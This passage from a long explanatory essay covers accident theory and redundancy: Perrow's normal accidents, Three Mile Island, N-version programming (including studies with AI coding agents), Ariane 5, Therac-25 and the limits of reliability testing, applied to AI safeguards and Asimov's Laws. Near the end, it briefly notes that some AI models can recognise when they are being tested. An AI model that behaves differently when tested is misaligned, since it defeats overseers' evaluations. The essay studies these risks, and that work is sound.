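Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the short history of American nuclear power, and in 1981 he predicted about sixteen more in the next five years. Across all the plants, that was 400 years of operation, or one accident or near accident for every 25 years that a reactor runs. American power reactors have since run for several thousand reactor-years without another melted core. There have been some near accidents, which his prediction included, but that category is so broad that almost any record would fit it. The record on the accidents people fear most is much better than his article would lead one to expect.

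### Did the managers have warnings?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks Perrow was wrong to call Three Mile Island, his own best case, a "normal accident". In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) attributes the accident to management failures, above all the failure to pass on information. He thinks the same explanation covers many disasters to which Perrow's theory does not apply.

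Much of the evidence for this is in Perrow's article. Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves of this kind had failed at least eleven times at other plants. One of those failures, on 24 September 1977, was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. The valve stuck open, the level in the pressuriser rose and the operators cut back the injection pumps. These events closely resembled the later accident, but the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only about nine per cent of capacity and the operators soon found the valve.

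Babcock and Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate. He understood what had happened, gave a seminar about it and wrote a memo suggesting that the firm warn every plant with similar equipment. His superior took up the matter. The memo then went to the customer service division, where it sat for months. When a colleague finally asked the manager about it at the water cooler, the manager said something like "there's no problem," and the colleague left unsure which problem he meant. The firm did not send the warning until after the accident at Three Mile Island, when it did so quickly.

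Meanwhile, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had written a report describing how a leak could make the pressuriser level rise, and how operators might then turn off the water that the core needed. The regulator received the report in November 1977 and acknowledged that it understood the problem, but told nobody else. Babcock and Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters.

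Perrow knew all this but denied that it made the accident preventable. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and the regulator had no reasonable way to analyse them. The manager who failed to act on the memo had other safety work that seemed more urgent. Some of the firm's own experts feared that leaving the pumps on would damage the plant. Perrow argued that people can tell which of the thousands of papers was the warning only after the accident, and that they can't heed a warning about an event they can't imagine.

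This reply is persuasive about the faint signals, such as a drain pipe that had been hot for weeks, but much less so about Davis-Besse. Several people did imagine the event, because they had just seen it, and they recommended a specific, inexpensive remedy. Perrow himself calls the Tennessee engineer's analysis "remarkably prescient", which weakens the claim that the event was unforeseeable. Hopkins has the better case on the facts of this accident.

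However, his argument proves less than it may seem to. Investigators can find an ignored warning after almost any accident, and it counts against the managers only if it stood out at the time from all the warnings that came to nothing. The Davis-Besse memo did stand out, but the next warning may not. Perrow was also right that an engineer can fully understand a fault that the person at the controls has never heard of, so passing on information is itself one of the difficulties of running a complex industry.

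### Safety as a problem of control

Engineers have objected to the theory on other grounds. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, but reject the conclusion that accidents in certain industries are therefore inevitable. Nancy Leveson works on the safety of aerospace systems and software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

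Leveson and colleagues begin by comparing Perrow's grid with accident records. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous cell, yet airliners very rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put mining, which has always been very dangerous, among the loosely coupled systems. These comparisons are not quite fair to Perrow, because he was trying to explain accidents in which failures combine unexpectedly, and a rock falling on a miner is not that kind of accident. Leveson and colleagues also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing that his theory would count as safe, but Perrow put chemical plants in the same cell as nuclear plants.

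The charge of vagueness is more serious. Perrow lists features instead of giving a way to measure complexity, and he admits in a footnote that he may have placed some systems on the grid according to how often they had accidents. If he did, the grid cannot explain the accidents. When a critic points to a safe system in the dangerous cell, a defender can always reply that it must be less tightly coupled than it looked, and no agreed test would settle the matter.

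Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow classifies whole industries as tightly or loosely coupled, when coupling depends on the particular design. Air traffic control's designers have deliberately loosened its coupling, even though aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting what passes between them and keeping enough space between aircraft that a controller usually has time to correct a mistake. Similarly, a nuclear reaction is inherently fast, but a plant's designers choose how much water its steam generators hold, which affects how long operators have to respond to a problem.

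They think that Perrow and his opponents make the same deeper mistake of assuming that accidents start with something breaking. In the most likely explanation of the 1999 crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, every part did what its designers specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief signal, as engineers knew they might. The software treated this signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Better sensors or a spare computer running the same program would not have helped. The system was unsafe despite its reliable parts because nobody had considered how the legs and the software would interact.

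Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first write down the conditions that must always hold, such as "the power must be off whenever the access door is open", and then ask what keeps each one true. A controller, such as a person, a program or a regulator, has to do this. It needs a correct picture of the system, a way of acting on it and feedback about the result. Accidents happen when one of these is missing or wrong.

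This approach fits Three Mile Island well. The condition was that water must cover the core. The injection pumps worked, so the operators could have kept it covered, but they misjudged the state of the plant because the feedback they received was wrong. The lamp showed the command sent to the relief valve instead of the valve's position, and no gauge measured the water level in the core. After the accident, the regulator required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open. Babcock and Wilcox also changed its system so that the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, which made the plant less dependent on the relief valve.

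The second change cost something, because a reactor that keeps running through a turbine fault is back in service sooner. Leveson and colleagues are open about this. Simple and loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, and they give it as an important reason why engineers don't make everything that way. But many improvements to safety need no extra layer of equipment. A factory can replace a toxic chemical with a harmless one, give its plugs different shapes so that nobody can connect the wrong wires, or fit an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions are met. Leveson considers redundancy, which means having more than one component or safeguard for the same task, to be among the least effective and most expensive methods. (Backups can also all fail for the same reason.)

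The control approach's developers have used it to analyse the management of the Space Shuttle, a missile defence system and outpatient surgery at a Boston hospital. In their model of a NASA programme, pressing engineers to work faster made the design considerably less safe and shortened the schedule by less than two per cent, because the engineers had to redo so much work. These studies show that people can learn something by applying the method to real organisations, but they do not compare accident rates with and without it.

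As Perrow would expect, the method also has a gap, because engineers can enforce a condition only after somebody has thought of it. The designers of the Mars lander knew about the signal from the legs and what the software did with such signals, but they still missed the combination. A systematic search will find more of these combinations than an unsystematic one, but no search is guaranteed to find them all.

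### How much of the theory survives

Perrow was right that small faults can add up to a disaster, that a safeguard can fail or mislead like any other part of the machine, and that having time to think helps prevent a disaster. His critics accept most of this. But his claim that disasters are inevitable in whole industries is wrong, because too much depends on how a particular machine is built and run.

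An accident can be inevitable in theory and still be too rare to matter, because anything that can happen will happen if the machine runs for long enough. Samir Shrivastava and his co-authors, whose work *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses at length, remark that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" when the wait is much longer than the system's lifetime. Perrow's theory gives no way to distinguish a plant that will melt down once in a million years, which is safe enough for most purposes, from one that will melt down once in thirty years, which is not.

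Engineers can deal with many of the accidents that Perrow called unavoidable, as Asimov would have hoped. But Asimov's examples, the hilt, the banister and the insulated wire, all belong to objects with few hidden interactions, where anyone can see what the safeguard does and whether it is still there. They are poor evidence about machines whose safeguards may be hard to understand.

### Where does AI belong on the grid?

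Some researchers think AI belongs in the same category as nuclear plants, or soon will. In *Viewpoint: Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) argue that AI systems are already highly complex and that their coupling will tighten as algorithms begin to interact directly. They conclude that a normal accident is only a matter of time.

The claim about complexity is easy to accept, because nobody designed the inner workings of a large neural network part by part. Its builders know less about how its parts affect one another than the operators of Three Mile Island knew about their pipes. The claim about coupling needs more care. Leveson's objection to classifying industries applies here too, because AI systems vary in design. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools or a robot body, over many steps, to complete a task.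 If it has to wait for a person's approval before it deletes a file or sends a payment, the system has slack. If its owner removes that step to save time, the same model becomes part of a tightly coupled system. Whether the prediction comes true therefore depends partly on choices that companies have yet to make. The prediction also shares a weakness with Perrow's, because "only a matter of time" gives no date or rate.

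Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem that appeared in the 1970s and 1980s with adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the machine they control. Such a controller learns from variation in its input. During a long calm period there is too little variation to learn from, and its internal estimates slowly drift until the machine suddenly starts to swing back and forth. The swings provide fresh information, the controller corrects itself, and everything looks normal again. Older, simpler controllers did not have this problem. An operator who had watched the machine run smoothly for months would have had no reason to expect the swings and would have found nothing wrong afterwards.

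Williams and Yampolskiy also apply the lesson of the misleading instruments to AI. One research team built a module that lets a simulated household robot explain its failures in plain language, for instance that an object was too far away to reach. The explanations were right about 90 per cent of the time and helped inexperienced users to correct the failure. But Williams and Yampolskiy point out that a false explanation can be worse than none, as when two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island contradicted each other and added to the confusion. A module that is usually right may be especially awkward, because users will learn to trust it and will have no way to recognise when it is wrong.

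Perrow's grid leaves out how much harm an accident does, which is why a university and a research laboratory can share a cell. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021), a thesis version of the same work, sets out a scheme that assesses harm separately. It rates the likely damage and how far away the victims may be. It also covers how quickly a person would have to intervene, whether anyone would be watching and whether the error could still be corrected. Williams tries the scheme on a Roomba vacuum cleaner, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay and HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These questions are more useful than a place on the grid because an engineer can answer them for a particular product and then alter the product to change the answers.

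Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed the 92 incidents then listed in a public database of AI failures. They found some kind of malicious intent in eight, and in six of those the intent was human, such as when users taught a chatbot to produce hate speech. In the remaining two, the AI itself could be seen as hostile. In one, computer-controlled opponents in a video game exploited a bug to overpower the human players. In the other, bots that different people had built to edit Wikipedia kept undoing each other's changes. In both cases, people had given the programs goals that conflicted with someone else's. The count dates from 2021, before AI agents were common, and it covers only failures that someone noticed and reported.

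## Does adding more safeguards solve the problem?

Asimov admitted that safeguards sometimes fail. The usual answer is redundancy, which means adding another safeguard. If the pressure cooker's valve jams, a second valve can let the steam out. How much safety the second valve adds depends mostly on whether the two valves fail for the same reasons.

### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and an engineer installs two. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely, the chance that both fail is the two chances multiplied together, or one in a million. With three independent safeguards, it is one in a billion.

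Now suppose that a tenth of the failures are common-cause failures, meaning that they have a cause that affects every copy, such as a design mistake, a flood or a careless technician who services them all. A tenth of one in 1,000 is one in 10,000, so both safeguards fail together from a shared cause once in 10,000 times. The other failures are still independent and coincide less than once in a million times, so they hardly affect the total.

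| Safeguards | Chance that all fail when needed |
|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 10,000 |
| The same two, plus an independent one that fails 1 time in 10 | about 1 in 100,000 |

The second safeguard is still worth having because it makes failure ten times rarer. The third copy adds almost nothing, since whatever disables the first two disables it too. An engineer who assumed independence would expect all three copies to fail together once in a billion times, underestimating the risk by a factor of 100,000. In practice, adding a mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons reduces failures far more than adding another excellent copy (last row).

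Independence is a reasonable assumption for parts that wear out, because two valves rarely wear through at the same moment. David Eckhardt of NASA and his co-workers point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that this assumption does not automatically hold for software. Programs don't wear out, and a mistake in a program is present in every copy from the first day.

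In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed a way around this, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. The scientists hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that hope. (Nancy Leveson later treated safety as a problem of control.) Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor, and it produced 241 results for each set of echoes.

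The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not weed out a mistake that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they estimated were equivalent to about twenty years of use. They counted a failure whenever a program's result differed from that of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

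Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under one per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that there would have been about 127 inputs with multiple failures if the programs had failed independently. In Knight and Leveson's statistical test, the observed number was about a hundred standard deviations above the number expected under independence, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

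The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Several people checking whether three points lay on a straight line remembered only one of the two angles at which this happens. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The students had not copied each other, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all occurred at both universities. More likely, some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody.

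Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They said that the programs were small, that the testing was inadequate and that students following a "casual programming process" could not provide a proper test of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. The critics had also claimed that programs failed independently without testing this statistically. Eckhardt's team, which included one of the critics, tested another set of programs and also rejected independence.

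Knight and Leveson won this part of the argument, although Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the matter debatable fifteen years later in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005). Lyu was one of the original critics. The result was also more limited than its reputation suggests, since Knight and Leveson had said that it applied to one problem and did not mean that the method never works.

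One critic, Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that a group of programs fails only when most of them give the same wrong answer, because three different wrong answers at least show that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, a program that aborted every time would be perfectly reliable.

Who is right depends on whether the machine can safely stop. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If they disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected itself and the crew could still land. Swedish State Railways also used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and any disagreement turned the signals red. Joseph's definition fits both systems because a disagreement is enough to prevent harm, but it does not fit a rocket that has just left the ground and cannot safely stop.

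### Ariane 5: a backup with the same fault

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), its flight control system had a spare for most of the important equipment. Two inertial reference systems measured how the rocket was pointing and moving and sent this information to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. One was active, while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over immediately. Both had the same hardware and software.

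Most of the software came from Ariane 4, an older rocket whose flights it suited very well. The software included a routine for aligning the unit before launch, which served no purpose after liftoff. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because, on earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown quickly. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the developers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

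During the flight the routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and tried to store it in a format that can't hold anything larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number was too big. The developers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and had protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it could never get that large, which was true on Ariane 4, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent.

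Under the specification, a unit that detected any such error had to report it, save a record and shut down its processor. The backup unit did so 36.7 seconds after the start of the sequence, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer had no working unit to switch to, and it interpreted the active unit's fault report as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply into the airstream, the boosters tore away and the rocket self-destructed.

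Everything that failed had followed its instructions. The shutdown rule was a sensible safeguard against a broken chip, because a broken chip in one unit is no evidence that the chip in the other is broken. The Inquiry Board criticised the Ariane programme's culture of considering only random hardware failures of this kind. When the fault was a design mistake, the rule led to "the switch-off of two still healthy critical units of equipment". A third identical unit would have switched itself off too. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates whatever happens. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the corrective measures, includes a change that stops a fault from shutting down the processor.

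One safeguard, the self-destruct system, did work. It responded when the links between the boosters and the main stage physically broke. It did not rely on orientation data from the inertial units, so their failure could not disable it.

### The Therac-25: a safeguard inside the program it guards

Ariane's designers added a backup that shared the main unit's faults. The designers of the Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation, left out safeguards that seemed unnecessary, with a similar result. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses, and some died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson later noted in *Medical Devices* that nobody had officially investigated the accidents, so parts of the history are missing.

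The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped build the Therac-20, which also had a computer, but only for convenience. Separate electrical circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from operating unsafely. For the Therac-25, AECL gave the computer more of this work and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. Leveson and Turner observe that companies were increasingly making this choice, either to save money or because they trusted software more than hardware.

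One person wrote the software over several years. Its parts could read and change the same stored values without proper coordination, so the result sometimes depended on exact timing. The machine could treat shallow tissue directly with an electron beam, or aim a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator who corrected the treatment type quickly enough could leave the strong beam on without the target in front of it. The program that made this error was also responsible for checking the set-up.

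AECL's 1983 safety analysis did not cover software errors. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced these errors, and they noted that software does not wear out, but it can still contain errors from the start. They gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. By comparison, the table above starts from one in 1,000.

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the patient told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said that was impossible. AECL blamed the second accident, in Ontario, on a faulty switch and told its customers that a modification had made the machine safer. In February 1986, a clinic in Yakima, Washington, suspected an overdose, and AECL told it that the machine could not have caused one. Both Tyler overdoses happened within the next two months. In 1987, after a sixth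 overdose, AECL recalled the machine for extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors.

Investigators later found related faults in the Therac-20's software. Nobody had noticed them or been hurt by them because the hardware interlocks stopped the beam. This is unusually good evidence that an independent safeguard can make a bad program harmless, although it was not a controlled experiment, because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways. The interlocks may also help explain why AECL trusted the software, since they made the old program look safer than it was.

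### When people are the backup

Unlike valves, people often work differently when someone else is doing the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials hurried to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who had earlier written a history of accidents with nuclear weapons, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this might make the sites less secure. He described three ways in which extra protection can backfire.

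One problem with adding safeguards is shared failure. Every new guard might help a thief, and knows where the other guards stand. If, for illustration, one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with ten guards has about a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one who would, and a site with 200 has about an 18 per cent chance. Whether the larger force is safer overall depends on how much damage a single traitor can do.

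People may also rely on each other to catch problems, which Sagan calls social shirking. If one inspector catches 90 per cent of faults, two who work equally hard and independently would catch 99 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 60 per cent, together they catch 84 per cent, fewer than one careful inspector would catch alone.

Something like this happened in the Ariane programme, though the Inquiry Board did not describe it as shirking. The engineers who ran the full flight simulations used models instead of the real inertial units, partly because they thought the units were already fully tested. The people who tested the units had not simulated Ariane 5's flight path, because the specification did not include it. Each group could point to someone else's check, but neither check would have found the fault.

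Sagan's last mechanism is overcompensation. Managers who believe new guards have made a site safer may use this to justify taking more risk, for example by storing more dangerous material there. The danger may then grow even if the guards work as intended.

Sagan shows that extra protection can backfire, but not how often it does. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan built a simplified computer simulation of a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. This helps show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but a simulation contains only the human behaviour its author puts in, so it can't measure how much real guards relax when colleagues arrive.

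### Where extra layers do work

Redundancy still helps, as Knight and Leveson's figures show. Their programs failed on average about 700 times in a million. When they combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, the average fell to about 40 in a million. If the failures had been independent, it would have fallen to roughly one in a million. A company that assumed independence would have badly underestimated its risk, but its system would still have been much safer than a single program.

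In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification and varied the agent, the AI model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

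Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But more than half of the individual programs never failed either, and a single very bad program accounted for over half of all the failures. Most of its errors were unique to it, so voting removed them. The groups that did fail still failed about 416 times on average, about as often as a typical faulty program did alone, because voting did not remove the mistakes that programs had in common.

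Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested programs by twelve AI models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request, but the failures were still not independent, and some that looked different had the same underlying cause.

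Having different programmers write the software provides some diversity, but adding a different kind of safeguard usually provides more. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks could stop the beam regardless of what the software did. The concrete building at Three Mile Island likewise didn't depend on the reactor's instruments. Such layers can still fail from the same cause, since an earthquake may both crack the building and cut the power. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers search for these common causes and change their designs to remove them. Knight and Leveson thought software needed something similar, but doubted that a simple method would be found.

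There is also a limit to how much reliability anyone can claim for combined safeguards. American aviation rules in effect allow a critical system on an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson wrote that nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee that level of reliability. Multiplying the small failure probabilities of several safeguards can quickly produce a figure of one in a billion, but that figure is only as good as the evidence that the failures are independent.

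### Three Laws in one brain

Asimov's everyday examples do well by this standard because the danger and the safeguard are separate enough that one can go wrong without the other. A slippery stair doesn't loosen the banister, and a sharp blade doesn't weaken the hilt.

The Three Laws sit in the same brain they are meant to restrain, so a single fault may disable both the robot's good behaviour and the safeguard against its bad behaviour. Having three laws doesn't help, because the Second and Third are not backups for the First. If a robot no longer recognises that it is hurting someone, the Second Law, which requires obedience, can stop it only if a person notices and gives an order, and the same faulty brain has to process that order. Rules trained into an AI model may have a similar weakness, since they share a network with the abilities they are supposed to control.

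Asimov could reply that the Laws are so deeply built into the brain that it cannot work without them, so any fault that destroys the Laws also stops the robot, much as the Gothenburg signals turned red. That would be an excellent design wherever a robot can safely stop. But robots in his stories don't always work this way. Nestor 10 was missing half of the First Law and still worked well enough to hide from the people looking for it.

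A robot also cannot reliably act as a backup for another of the same model. In Calvin's test with the electric cables, all 62 unmodified robots had an intact First Law, and all 62 concluded that they should stay put. If the danger had been real, none of them would have tried to save the man, and he would have died. People watching from outside, who did not share the robots' positronic design, finally stopped Nestor 10.

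## Can engineers show that safeguards are good enough before use?

Asimov promised that robots would be as safe as people could make them. A buyer would also want to know how safe that is. The maker of a pressure cooker can measure its valve's reliability by running thousands of valves through years of cooking and counting how many stick. This doesn't work for a safeguard that must almost never fail, because nobody can run a test for long enough.

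### How long a test would have to be

If a system fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). When r is 3/T, this chance is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller still at higher failure rates. So if such a system runs for T hours without failing, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/T.

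By this rule, 3,000 hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 hours. Demonstrating the aviation standard of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Running 10,000 units at once would cut this to 34 years, but a single failure would make the test longer.

Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, and found that testers should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

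A standard of one failure in a billion hours is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if a system fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini also show that a program's perfect record is weak evidence that it will keep running without failure. If someone with no previous opinion about a program sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. An engineer who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more optimistic, but that confidence comes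 almost entirely from those reasons rather than from the test.

Programmers fix the faults they find, so a program gets better during testing. The improvement slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long test.

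Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate far more hours of use. But they say the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. A billion simulated hours of Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault that destroyed Ariane 5. Realism is even harder with AI models, some of which can recognise when they are being tested.

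### What engineers use instead

Builders don't need to test a banister for 340,000 years to trust it. They make it strong enough to hold several people and can then be confident that it will hold one, because a beam that bears a heavy load will also bear a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software doesn't behave so smoothly. Ariane's alignment routine could store 32,767 correctly but not 32,768. There is no obvious way to make a program three times stronger than it needs to be, so engineers need other reasons to trust it.

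One option is mathematical proof, which can cover every possible input. Engineers describe the program and its required behaviour in a formal language, then prove that the program always behaves as required. The proof may contain a mistake, but a more serious problem is that it applies to the description, not to the machine in the world. Ariane 5's inertial units were following their specification when they shut themselves down, so proving that they would follow it could not have saved the rocket. To prove that a robot obeys Asimov's First Law, engineers would first have to define harm formally.

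Experience with similar designs also helps, though less than people tend to assume. If a method has produced a good system in all n attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that the next system will be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of a bad system. This calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

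Engineers can also calculate how reliable a system is from the failure rates of its parts, which are much easier to test. This works well for parts that wear out. But analysts usually base the calculation on the design, so they leave out whatever the designers overlooked. They may also assume that backups fail independently, which is very hard to check. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, two of them will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, the system is about a thousand times less reliable than calculated, but a hundred-year test would probably not reveal this.

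Because none of these methods is enough by itself, companies often combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "this robot arm will not crush anyone working beside it". The company breaks this into smaller claims, for instance that the sensors will detect anyone within two metres and that the brake will stop the arm in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence, which may be a test, a calculation or a proof. The company must also state its assumptions so that critics can challenge them one at a time.

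The older approach is to require good practice, such as particular reviews and tests, without asking for evidence of how often the system will fail. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, aviation authorities did this for software because they considered no method of estimating software errors trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini thought this inconsistent, because the authorities wanted a very low chance of failure but accepted evidence that could not establish it. Some engineers reply that asking for a numerical estimate only tempts people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini answer that nobody can say which practices are better without some idea of how often the resulting systems fail, and they are surely right.

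A safety case makes the reasoning easier to examine, but it cannot make the evidence much stronger. Combining a long successful test with a good development method justifies only somewhat more confidence than either alone. The person who writes a safety case also usually works for a company that wants to sell the system, so how far the case can be trusted depends a good deal on who checks it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

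The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is the best-known attempt to calculate the risk of a disaster before it had happened. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it for the American nuclear regulator. No core had yet melted at a large commercial plant, so his team had no record of such accidents to calculate from. They drew up chains of events that might lead to a melted core, such as a pipe breaking and the emergency pumps then failing to start. They estimated the probability of each step from the records of similar equipment and from judgements about human error. They then multiplied the probabilities along each chain, added up the results, and got about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

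The core at Three Mile Island melted four years later. By Perrow's count, American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so if the estimate was right, the chance that a core would have melted was only about 2 per cent. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The estimate implies about one core melt in that time, but there have been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

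Whether this discredits the estimate depends on which melts we count. A single earthquake and tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, so it may be fairer to count them as one event. Chernobyl was a Soviet design, but Rasmussen's team had analysed two American plants. The table gives the chance of at least as many melts as occurred, assuming the estimate was right and the events were independent.

| What we count | Melts expected | Melts counted | Chance of at least that many |
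|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Fukushima as one event | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Fukushima as one event, without Chernobyl | about 1 | 2 | 26% |
| American plants only (roughly 5,000 reactor-years) | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |

The first row would be strong evidence against the estimate, while the last two are unremarkable. Other choices, such as including experimental reactors like Fermi 1, would make the record look worse. The plants have changed since 1975, as defenders can also point out, but most of the changes should have made them safer than the ones Rasmussen's team analysed.

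A review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the figure was too high or too low. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study was better at identifying what might go wrong than at estimating how often. It had identified small leaks and human error as larger sources of risk than the huge pipe break that preoccupied regulators, and the accident involved both.

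### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The estimates for the Space Shuttle are easier to check. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he recorded NASA estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly one in 100, and management at one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

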